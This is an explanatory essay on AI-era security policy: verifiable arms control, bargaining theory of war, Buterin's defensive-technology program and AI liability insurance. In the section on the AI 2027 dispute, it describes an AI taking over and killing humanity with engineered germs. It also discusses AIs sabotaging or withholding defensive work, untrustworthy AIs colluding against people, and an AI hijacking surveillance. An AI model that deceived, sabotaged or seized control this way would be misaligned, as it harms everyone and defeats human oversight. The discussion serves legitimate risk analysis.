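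Redaction removes whatever the inspectors don't need. A data center might keep a record of every job, including its owner, purpose and code, and software could delete everything except the number of chips used. Query filtering restricts what inspectors can ask. They could ask whether any job had exceeded the limit, but not what a particular laboratory was working on. Rate control restricts how often they can ask, because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one site among a million. Time windows make access expire, so a state whose relations with its inspectors turn hostile isn't left with permanent observers.

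Multi-party permission is useful for records that are too sensitive for any one government to hold. The two states could encrypt the full logs and divide the key among five holders, at least three of whom would have to act together to open them. The inspected state could not block a justified search by withholding its own part of the key. Drexler also wants AI systems to search large amounts of data for suspicious patterns, under rules about what they may flag and to whom. In the example, software would examine every job but alert people only to those that matched a pattern both states had approved.

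Drexler would use the same tools within countries against threats such as bioterrorism. He argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. He offers as a truism that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". Most of the difficulty is in positioning it, because the software would have to be in every laboratory that makes DNA, including those in countries that don't want it, and somebody would have to decide what it looked for. Drexler concedes that this level of intervention immediately suggests dystopian prospects. His arrangement would show officials far less than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, but it might still collect a great deal of information, so citizens would depend on the people who set and enforce the rules for releasing it.

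### When inspection is itself a threat

Keeping secrets from inspectors may be the hardest part of arms control. World military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2016, yet states seldom agree to save some of that money by limiting arms. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors who see enough to be sure of a state's compliance may also learn how to defeat that state. The paper finds the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, insufficient because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go anywhere.

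In a mathematical model of arms control, one state might arm and another might watch it. A deal must be transparent enough that the watching state is likely to catch cheating, so that the other state is better off complying. It must also be secure, meaning that inspection doesn't reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. If inspection revealed only whether the watched state was complying, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough for a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Otherwise the two requirements can conflict. If the watching state needs a 53 percent chance of catching a cheat, and the watched state considers anything above 40 percent unsafe, they cannot agree on any level of inspection.

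Coe and Vaynman find this conflict between inspection and security in Iraq before the 2003 war. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, and he had suspended his programs by 1996. But inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that concealed the weapons programs and also protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspections, and senior American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that the war would not have happened if inspection had been safe for Saddam. That is a strong claim, since the United States was already working to remove him, but their explanation of his behavior draws on recordings of his meetings.

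The same conflict shaped arms talks between the world wars. The great powers limited their largest warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, partly because commercial aircraft factories could quickly switch to military production. Inspection could have worked, but Britain refused it for fear of revealing how poorly prepared it was.

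The best evidence for Drexler's approach is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it could not accept them on its own territory. American negotiators later proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the other missiles made there. This redaction in hardware helped make the treaty possible. Coe and Vaynman add that both sides came to see the remaining risk to their secrets as small.

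It will be harder to do the same for AI. Inspection has to be most intrusive when a weapon is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods, and military software is all three. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. Drexler wants countries to convert their offensive industries to defense, and he sees the similarity between the two as an advantage because investments made for the arms race would keep their value. But a factory that can easily switch from offense to defense can also switch back, so inspectors would have to keep watching it.

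Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could do the inspecting and report only whether a state was complying. States hesitate to rely on one because it might be biased, or their rival might infiltrate it. Using software whose code both sides had examined as the inspector would reduce that worry, though each side would still have to trust the machine it ran on and the data it received. The software could also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one job in a thousand at a data center that ran 10,000 jobs a day, it would raise ten false alarms daily. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that keeps its promises may be punished anyway.

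### Coercive cooperation

Drexler expects three obstacles to rivals accepting even a good arrangement: ignorance of what is possible, military institutions built around winning, and fear that the other side will take advantage of any concession. He proposes "coercive cooperation", in which one state presses another to accept an arrangement that would benefit both. Some of the pressure could come from ordinary diplomatic leverage, but most would come from the dangers of the arms race. He also hopes to win over the military establishment by giving arms makers and intelligence agencies larger roles in building defenses and verifying agreements.

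Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A state that says it will defend its own territory is giving a warning, because it would do so anyway. A state that promises a nuclear strike if someone attacks its ally is making a threat, and others may doubt that it would accept the consequences. Drexler wants governments to warn one another that continuing the race risks destroying every nation in it. Nobody can call this warning a bluff, because no government has to carry it out.

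The warning works only if leaders believe it. On Drexler's numbers, a state that signed an agreement without inspections would get 95 if its rival kept the agreement and −100 if its rival cheated, while an open race is worth 0. Signing is better than racing if the chance of betrayal is below about 49 percent. But leaders may expect the rivalry to drag on without disaster, as the Cold War did. If they value that at 50 instead of 0, they should sign only when the chance of betrayal is below about 23 percent.

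Drexler also argues that if a state understands mutual security and still rejects it, the refusal is a sign of possible hostile intent and would justify its rival in arming further. Iraq shows how dangerous this inference can be, since its government resisted inspection to protect itself and had no weapons of mass destruction left to hide. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he also counts military buildup as useful leverage for this kind of diplomacy. But he writes in *Coercive Cooperation* that deterrence and the pursuit of superiority become indistinguishable in an AI race, so a rival would see the buildup without being able to tell its purpose.

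### Why bargains fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two rational states sometimes go to war when both would prefer a deal. Suppose they are arguing over $100, and each could pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Each would end up with $30 on average from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fighting wastes $40 in total, which always leaves room for a bargain. Fear and weapons alone therefore can't explain war. Something must also stop the states from finding a bargain or from trusting each other to keep it.

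One obstacle is that each state has private information about its own strength, which it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, but explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia prepare. If both sides in the $100 dispute were sure of victory, each would hold out for $80 and no split would satisfy both.

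Rivals in AI would have the same difficulty, because software is easy to hide and a flaw in an enemy's computers is useful only until the enemy repairs it. Structured transparency could help if it let a state prove it had a capability without showing how the capability worked.

Another obstacle is that some stakes can't be divided, though Fearon finds this less convincing. He gives more weight to the commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. This can happen when attacking first gives a large advantage. In the $100 dispute, if whoever attacks first wins 60 percent of the time, each side needs at least $40 to stay at peace. At 70 percent each needs $50, and above that no split can prevent an attack. If defense is so strong that an attacker wins only 30 percent of the time, each side needs just $10,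 so almost any split would hold. Defense makes cooperation safer because rivals can divide things unevenly, or misjudge each other somewhat, without either having a reason to attack.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first causes many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 strongly believed in this advantage, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks the advantage mainly makes other problems worse by leaving fewer bargains that both sides could accept.

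### The last scramble

Fast growth makes the commitment problem worse because it can shift power faster than states can compensate one another. Fearon argues that a declining state may attack even if it does not expect a later invasion, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Suppose two states dispute something that yields $100 a year indefinitely. Each values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, so the stake is worth $1,000 today. A war would cost the declining state $100, and its chance of winning is 50 percent this year but only 20 percent from next year on.

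If a state fights now, it can expect $400. If it waits, war next year would be worth only $100, so its rival would have no reason to offer more than that. Even if the rival gave up the entire $100 this year, waiting would be worth only $190. Both states would gain from a promise to keep sharing fairly, but no one can enforce it.

The speed of the change is the main problem. If the same decline were spread evenly over five years, the rising state could keep the peace each year with concessions from that year's income. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk a wider war partly because they feared Russia would soon be too strong. Fearon thinks this fear made war more likely but was not enough to cause it.

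Abundance could set off a last rush to gain position just before growth takes off, when a small lead might determine each side's share of everything that follows. Suppose the disputed income will rise from $100 a year to $100,000 a year after the first year. Losing one percentage point of its chance of winning now costs a state about $9,000, but its rival has at most $100 to offer as compensation. The rival would have to pay the rest out of future wealth, which requires a promise that neither side can trust.

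This calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable. Drexler's resource model suggests that a state would be almost as content with a tenth of an enormous stock as with half of it. If so, a small loss of position matters much less, provided the state is confident of keeping its tenth. Defenses could give it that confidence by limiting what a stronger rival can take by force. In the $100-a-year example, if defenses were good enough that the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 50 to 45 percent, waiting would be worth up to $415, compared with $400 for fighting, and a bargain would be possible again.

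The danger is greatest before those defenses are ready. A state that expects to fall behind, or to face a rival whose defenses are complete, has the strongest reason to act while it still can. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes remove this motive by giving up some of its new strength. Similarly, European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals gain some too. A country that leads in AI could give its rivals computing power, or copies of its defensive systems if those can't be used to attack.

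Such transfers are also risky, because what one side gives away may help the other demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Fearon's analysis suggests that this problem disappears if states can trade strength in pieces small enough that no single piece changes the odds much. Computing power is easier to divide this way than islands are.

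Drexler expects governments to turn to defense only under pressure, and that timing remains a problem. Arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. But if output is doubling every few months by then, the balance of power may change several times before negotiators agree on inspections. Governments would do better to begin sharing defenses and testing inspection methods before the growth starts, when each step changes the odds only slightly.

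## What does d/acc propose to build, and is there time?

Drexler would have rival governments build their defenses together, and he expects them to begin only under pressure. Buterin doesn't want to wait for them. Much of what his program, d/acc, would build already exists in some form, including air filters, virus tests and secure software. It is much less certain that people could deploy enough of it before AI becomes dangerous.

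### Four kinds of defense

In his 2023 essay, Buterin sorts defenses into four kinds. Two deal with the physical world, one at the scale of buildings and supply lines and the other at the scale of germs. The other two deal with information. Cyber defense covers cases where reasonable people agree who the attacker is, such as someone breaking into a bank account, while information defense covers cases where they may not, such as a misleading post about an election.

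On the larger physical scale, he thinks missile defenses matter less than infrastructure that keeps working when supplies stop. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so he wants communities to be able to live without distant suppliers. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war with Russia. Rivals also have little reason to fear things like solar panels and stored food, so Jervis's worry about missile shields applies only weakly to them.

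For biology, Buterin's model is the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning the water. The pipes protected even people who had never heard of the disease's cause, and he wants buildings to protect people in the same way by cleaning the air. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, pays for vaccines, cheap tests and software that scans public data for early signs of epidemics. It requires the projects to be open source.

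Buterin concedes that computer security is generally terrible, but he thinks people underrate its progress. Anyone who broke into the right digital wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of that money has gone unstolen for over a decade. He also promotes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. Someone could prove to a website that they are a citizen of a country and have only one account, without revealing which citizen they are. Drexler's structured transparency would let states do roughly the same thing, proving specific facts while keeping other information private.

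Both ideas depend on unbreakable codes. In October 2026, Buterin warned that AI could weaken the cryptography that protects digital money and private messages, according to Ishtiaque (2026) in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that by early December the US government and eight large companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. People can replace weak codes, but doing so everywhere takes time, and a flaw in a widely used code would expose all its users at once.

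Vitalik Buterin's favorite example of information defense is Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that attaches corrections to posts. It picks the notes that users across the political spectrum approve of, rather than the most popular ones. He also wants crypto wallets and browsers to warn people about scams.

### What each word in the name is for

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains the program by describing what would go wrong without each part of its name. If people dropped "defensive" and spread powerful technology widely, no single group would rule at first. But attacking would be easy, so there would be a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in power for good.

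If d/acc dropped "decentralized", officials would build and control the defenses, and the officials might be the danger. Vitalik Buterin gives Covid as his example. Governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, which he thinks may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization then took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and compulsory distancing and vaccination produced a political backlash.

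Without the "acceleration" in d/acc, its supporters would try to stay safe by slowing technology down. Buterin objects that delay does great harm and that whoever cheats most discreetly gets ahead. He grants that slowing down can work for a time, and counts the limited spread of nuclear weapons as a success so far.

The Covid examples show that central authorities make serious mistakes, but they don't show that scattered groups would make fewer. Cleaner air in every school and office would probably come from building codes, which governments write. Buterin can accept that, since he allows for some government intervention.

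### Armor the sheep

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, wants more defenses that "armor the sheep", limiting the damage whoever the attacker is, and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting requires watching people closely enough to catch an attacker in time, as Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would. Buterin argues that nobody can do this everywhere in a world without a single ruling power, and that a state that tries will alarm its neighbors. He adds that a powerful AI could take over a surveillance system and turn it against the public.

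Buterin's 2023 essay adds a reason from his experience with Gitcoin, a platform that gives grants to software projects. Gitcoin let donors signal which projects they thought served the public, and Buterin proposed that donors should also be able to pay to reduce a project's grant. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that groups are much worse at deciding whom to penalize than whom to reward. Good defenses reduce the number of decisions about whom to penalize. If the internet were secure, for instance, governments would have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch individual hackers.

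Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that armor is better where people can have it. But he points out in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. Buterin had already conceded in 2023 that nobody wants to live in literal body armor, so the two disagree mainly about which threats, like murder, call for pursuing attackers rather than armoring everyone.

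Suppose 100 people each attempt an attack that would kill 10,000. If police stop 95 of them, 50,000 people die. If armor instead prevents 90 percent of the deaths in every attack, 100,000 die. Police save more lives than this armor if they stop more than 90 of the attackers, and using both cuts the deaths to 5,000. Contagious germs are different because they die out if they can't reach enough new people. Once armor is good enough to make that happen, it matters much less how many attackers the police miss.

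### A pandemic that fades without a mandate

In his January 2025 essay, Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Pocket air testers can detect it within a day, and most people do nothing special because filters already clean the air around them. About 60 percent follow simple advice to put on a mask if the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Two months later, a pandemic that might have been five times worse than Covid is over.

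He gives no other figures, but invented ones can show how this would work. Suppose each case would infect 4 others if nobody did anything, and air filtering halves that to 2. If 60 percent of people cut the transmission they cause by 90 percent, average transmission falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 of its previous level. Each case then infects 2 × 0.46 = 0.92 others, so 100 cases lead to 92 and then to 85, and the outbreak shrinks without a mandate. If each case would otherwise infect 6 others, the same measures reduce that to about 1.4, and the outbreak still grows. They are enough to shrink it only if the starting number is below about 4.3.

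| Infections per case with no defenses | Filters halve the spread | Filters halve the spread and 60% follow the advice | Filters cut the spread to a quarter and 60% follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.69 |
| 15 (about as contagious as measles) | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The last column uses a more optimistic figure for clean air, which Buterin gave in July 2025. He thought better air could cut transmission fourfold, prompt testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune systems 1.5-fold. Together these give an 18-fold reduction, and he put the likely range at 10 to 20, which he considered enough to stop even measles. An 18-fold reduction would make a disease as contagious as measles die out, since each case would infect 0.83 people on average instead of 15, but after a 10-fold reduction each case would still infect 1.5. The threefold cut from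 testing and quarantine would also be hard to achieve. If those who comply reduce their transmission by 90 percent, 74 percent of people have to comply.

An outbreak in which each case infects 0.92 others also fades slowly. If each round of infection takes five days, cases halve about every six weeks. To go from 1,000 new cases to one in two months, as in a story like Buterin's, each case would have to infect only about 0.56 others. In his story, vaccines arrive within weeks, which would help a great deal.

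Defenses that don't stop an outbreak can still make it easier for vaccines to stop it. For the germ that starts with a reproduction number of 6, the filters and the advice slow the doubling of cases from about every two days to about every eleven. They also reduce the share of people a fully protective vaccine has to reach to stop the outbreak from 83 percent to 28 percent.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people mix evenly. If the 40 percent who ignore the advice mostly meet one another, each case among them infects nearly two others, and the outbreak keeps growing in that group. An attacker can also choose the germ, and would have good reason to pick one whose reproduction number starts well above 4.3. Because filters also protect people who ignore the advice, a country that fears attack would gain more from better filters than from an equal improvement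 in public compliance.

### The dispute over AI 2027

The case against d/acc is strongest when the attacker is an AI. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a story about how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. In the worse of its two endings, the leading American company, "OpenBrain", races its Chinese rival, and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 quietly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered germs and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the survivors.

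Buterin accepts the story's speed for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. By 2029 the story has cures for cancer and aging, yet everyone except the leading AI still defends themselves much as people do today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings. Constant sequencing of the air would make it hard for a germ to spread unnoticed. He expects such a war would still harm people, but he thinks a high chance that the attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

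He makes similar arguments about the other ways an AI might take over. Developers could use AI to find the flaws in their programs before releasing them, which would leave hackers little to exploit. People could resist persuasion with help from their own AI advisers, slightly less capable than the persuader but working for them. He admits that getting these to everyone would be very hard, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers. All of this works only if Consensus-1 does not control every local security force, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and has not talked people out of defending themselves.

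The critics' main answer is that the same untrusted AIs would build the defenses. Kokotajlo points out that in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal advisers to hand out. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, commented on his post that the best AIs would all belong to one coalition, which could leave out a crucial defense or build it badly. Demski also thinks a superintelligence would probably have a better plan than people could think of, which limits what anyone can prove by answering known plans one by one.

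Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeover, replied that sabotage risks discovery. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, the company would have reason to suspect it and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would notice. He compared the AI to OpenAI, which he said could do much more to prevent a concentration of power. People don't see its inaction as proof of bad intent because they disagree about what it should do.

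Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought pressure from a whole company would have more effect than pressure from a few worried outsiders. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining leaders who trusted their AI and worried about China and terrorists instead. So the company has some chance of getting honest work on defense if its leaders are suspicious of their AI. Otherwise, Davidson's test will probably never take place.

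Some defenses require more trust in their designers than others. A technician with a particle counter can tell whether an air filter works, and engineers understood filters long before any AI could have sabotaged them. A new treatment that alters the immune system is much harder to check, as is an AI adviser that may be subtly misleading its user. The critics' objection is strongest against the more futuristic items on Buterin's list, such as a wearable device that prints and injects medicines.

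Surviving the first attack may not be enough either. Kokotajlo argues that even if France's power grid were safe from hackers, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built in both the United States and China. This also weakens Buterin's point about deterrence, because the risk of a partial failure deters an AI only if the survivors could do it serious harm afterwards.

### How long, and how many rivals

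Several of the disagreements are about timing. Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind an untrustworthy one would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month gap is fine, because both the takeover and the rollout of defenses would involve years of physical construction. Who is right depends on what the attack requires. Suppose the defenders need two years to install their equipment and start six months after the attacker. If the attacker needs three years to build an army of robots, the defenders finish six months before the attack is ready. If the attacker needs only a germ and a few laboratories, which take one year to prepare, the defenders finish a year and a half too late.

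How much the same lead matters also depends on how fast AI improves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the abilities of the leading AI and the second stays the same. If growth speeds up, the ratio widens, and after a single great leap the leader may take over before anyone else can catch up. A six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if abilities double every six months, but 64 times as capable if they double every month.

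Physical supply may slow attackers and defenders alike. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the engineer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) argues that human speed seldom limits manufacturing. Making a chip takes three months and shipping goods from China takes three weeks, however clever the software is. Such delays would slow an AI building a robot army, but they would also slow the supply of air filters, so they help defenders only if the defenders order first.

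Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI would kill everyone, doubts that defenders ever act in time. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared. He also said that even after Covid, governments neither stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested heavily in defenses. The anniversary post for his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes a partial counterexample, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which the company announced in April 2026 to head off a cybersecurity crisis. But Anthropic began it only after finding that its Mythos model could hack as well as a nation-state, and by July other AI agents were breaking into companies.

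Buterin agrees that markets won't produce enough defense on their own, but he argues that deliberate effort can. He cites the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. That example supports prohibition at least as well as it supports defense.

The other disagreements are about how many independent AI developers there will be, and whether any of them will have a trustworthy AI. Buterin relies on a strong second-best AI that the leader doesn't control. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or crush them before it matters. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one would still need a trustworthy AI, and he thinks building one would set a company back more than three months. Demski doubts that even hundreds of companies would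 help much, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Davidson concludes that if a single company with a trustworthy AI can protect everyone else, governments shouldn't merge all the companies into one project, which Buterin would welcome.

Finnveden expects that several untrustworthy AIs could also cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson replied that one of them could do better by informing on the rest, since people can back a deal with courts and laws, while the conspirators could rely only on each other's word. Finnveden still thought people were unlikely to make a generous enough offer, and Davidson came to agree that AIs might become better than people at striking deals. He added that an AI with limited wants might settle for little. Drexler's argument about abundance also depends on wants being limited.

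In 2023, Buterin called a balance among superintelligent AIs inherently unstable, because the strongest might improve itself and pull away. He had seen how hard it is to keep power dispersed even in Ethereum, where one program's share of the network fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent only because people worked deliberately to reduce it. By July 2025 he wanted to spread AI capabilities widely to preserve a balance of power, but he still opposed any effort to speed up the most advanced AI.

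### Slowing down while building

Critics from the AI safety community told Buterin that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, which would leave too little time to build his defenses. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay. He responded by proposing legal liability for harm and, if that wasn't enough, a soft pause that would temporarily cut the world's AI computing power. He regards both as stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He also thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

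A slowdown helps only if people keep building defenses during it. Suppose defenders need eight years to equip the world's buildings by ordinary means, or two years with advanced AI. Suppose also that their AI is six months behind the leader's, and that the leading AI could attack a year after it arrives. Without a slowdown, the defenses are ready about sixteen months too late. If governments delay advanced AI by about five and a half years and installation continues at the ordinary pace, the defenses are ready in time. If nothing is installed during the delay, the defenses are still about sixteen months late, even if the delay lasts ten years.

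Slowing down AI also delays any defense that needs advanced AI to design it, though not filters, lamps or masks, so it can work against part of Buterin's program. In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin says it is safer for superintelligence to come in ten years than in three, and safer still in thirty. He thinks the least intrusive way to delay it is a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Some of the technology for securing computers would also help inspectors verify such a treaty. His main worry is that armed forces will insist on an exemption. A slowdown that applied only to civilians could leave the most dangerous developers even further ahead.

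In July 2026, Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly and disclosing everything except their model weights, the numbers that make a trained AI work. This plan would meet both of Kokotajlo's main objections to d/acc, since it would give defenders more than a decade and keep any one developer from getting far ahead. The AI Futures Project says that governments probably won't listen.

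Calls to slow down have also come from inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the major Western AI companies asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which Mowshowitz described in early December 2026. It lists five things Amodei thinks AI legislation needs to include, along with steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Whether such laws would help Buterin depends on what they require. If companies only had to control their own models, hospitals and power grids could remain as vulnerable as before.

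Buterin's aims have changed little in 2026. In February he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), which is consistent with his long-standing preference for AI as a tool over AI that acts alone. His newest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), is about who should be allowed to lead. In it he attacks a strategy that Scott Alexander calls "Plan C", in which the safety-minded companies race ahead, pause at the critical moment to make their AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin says this is in practice the same as the nationalist plan to win the race because "we are the good guys".

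*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he would prefer a mutual pause that included governments or, failing that, a pause among the safety-minded companies. Both men want a negotiated slowdown, but they differ over what to do if nobody will negotiate. Alexander would then want the most careful company to be in front. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarizes Buterin's alternative as a combination of public model weights, widely distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Publishing weights would give defenders everywhere better tools and shrink the leader's advantage, but it would also make a later slowdown harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

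## Which incentives would do the work of bans?

Liability, the first of Buterin's two stopgaps for AI, leaves a technology legal but makes people pay for the harm they do with it, which raises *C* in the inequality *pG − C > B*. Governments and donors could also pay for defenses that no company would build for profit. AI agents could negotiate terms between those who create a risk and those exposed to it.

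### Making people pay for harm

Buterin prefers liability to detailed rules because rules go out of date. A 2024 California bill that never became law would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million, and the costs of other new models began to shift from training to use. Lawmakers can make people pay for damage without predicting how engineers will build the next model.

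He would make users liable first, because they decide what an AI does. Users who have to pay for damage will want systems that follow instructions, which he thinks are much less likely to go rogue than systems that act alone. User liability also gives AI companies less reason to watch their customers or refuse service to whole countries. But many users could not pay for a catastrophe, and some are anonymous. He would therefore extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service, on the principle that anyone who keeps control of a system has some duty to the public to use that control.

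Even developers may not have enough money to pay for the harm they cause. Economists call a company judgment-proof when the harm it could cause is much larger than everything it owns. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem in start-ups that sell automated legal help to thousands of people. The paper relies on the economist Steven Shavell, who argued that parties disregard any liability beyond their assets.

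Suppose a company's work carries a 1 percent chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year. If the company has only $100 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $1 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would save society $50 million a year but save the company only $500,000, so the company would decline it. A company with more assets would save more.

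| Company's assets | Its expected payment per year | What the safeguard saves it per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion or more | $100 million | $50 million |

A company needs about $4 billion before this safeguard pays for itself. Greater size stops helping when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. If an engineered pandemic cost $10 trillion, a company worth $500 billion could pay at most a twentieth of the damage, and if the pandemic killed nearly everyone, few people would be left to sue.

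Buterin's most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable too. If an AI broke into a hospital's servers and used them in a catastrophic attack, the hospital would have to pay for part of the damage. He hopes this would push the owners of computers and laboratories everywhere to secure them.

Whether the rule would work depends on how many owners share the bill. With the same 1 percent chance of a $10 billion harm, if an attacker needs any one of 1,000 gene synthesizers, each machine adds $100,000 a year to society's expected losses. But an owner with only $50 million in assets couldn't pay the full damages, and would expect to pay just $500 a year. At the other extreme, an attack that took over a million ordinary computers out of a billion would leave each owner with a bill of $10,000. Most could pay that, but the bill is so unlikely that its expected cost is ten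 cents a year, too little to persuade anyone to update their software. The rule works best between these cases. If the attacker needed 1,000 of the world's 10,000 large data centers, each owner would expect to pay $10,000 a year, and most could afford the $10 million bill if it came.

### Insurance and near misses

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when people can't pay for the harm they might do. If the law made the company in the example insure itself for the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year. The safeguard would cut the premium by $50 million, so the company would buy it. LawAI, a research institute for AI law, argues that insurers act as private regulators because they profit when their customers take fewer risks. Car insurers, for example, run safety training programs and monitor how people drive.

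Large insurers have been backing away from AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that such exclusions are also spreading through the policies that cover professional mistakes. Some specialist insurers are starting to cover AI. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a new policy for businesses that let AI agents act for them. Such a policy covers an agent's everyday mistakes but would not cover the damage from a pandemic.

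Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI. Car accidents happen mostly one at a time, but a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, so having many customers doesn't spread the risk. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy changes to help build a market for AI insurance.

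Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners of American reactors buy private insurance and then share the cost of any larger accident among themselves, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Sharing gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. But the owners owe nothing beyond that total, so they have no financial reason to worry about greater harm.

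In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI causes harm that its maker can afford to pay for, and the incident could easily have become a disaster, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which summarizes a talk by Weil, adds strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities.

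If the same company has 200 near misses for every catastrophe, each should cost it a two-hundredth of $10 billion, or $50 million, on top of the actual damage. With about two near misses a year, it would pay $100 million annually, the full expected cost of what it does. If there are only 10 near misses for every catastrophe, each should cost $1 billion, and a company with $100 million is judgment-proof again.

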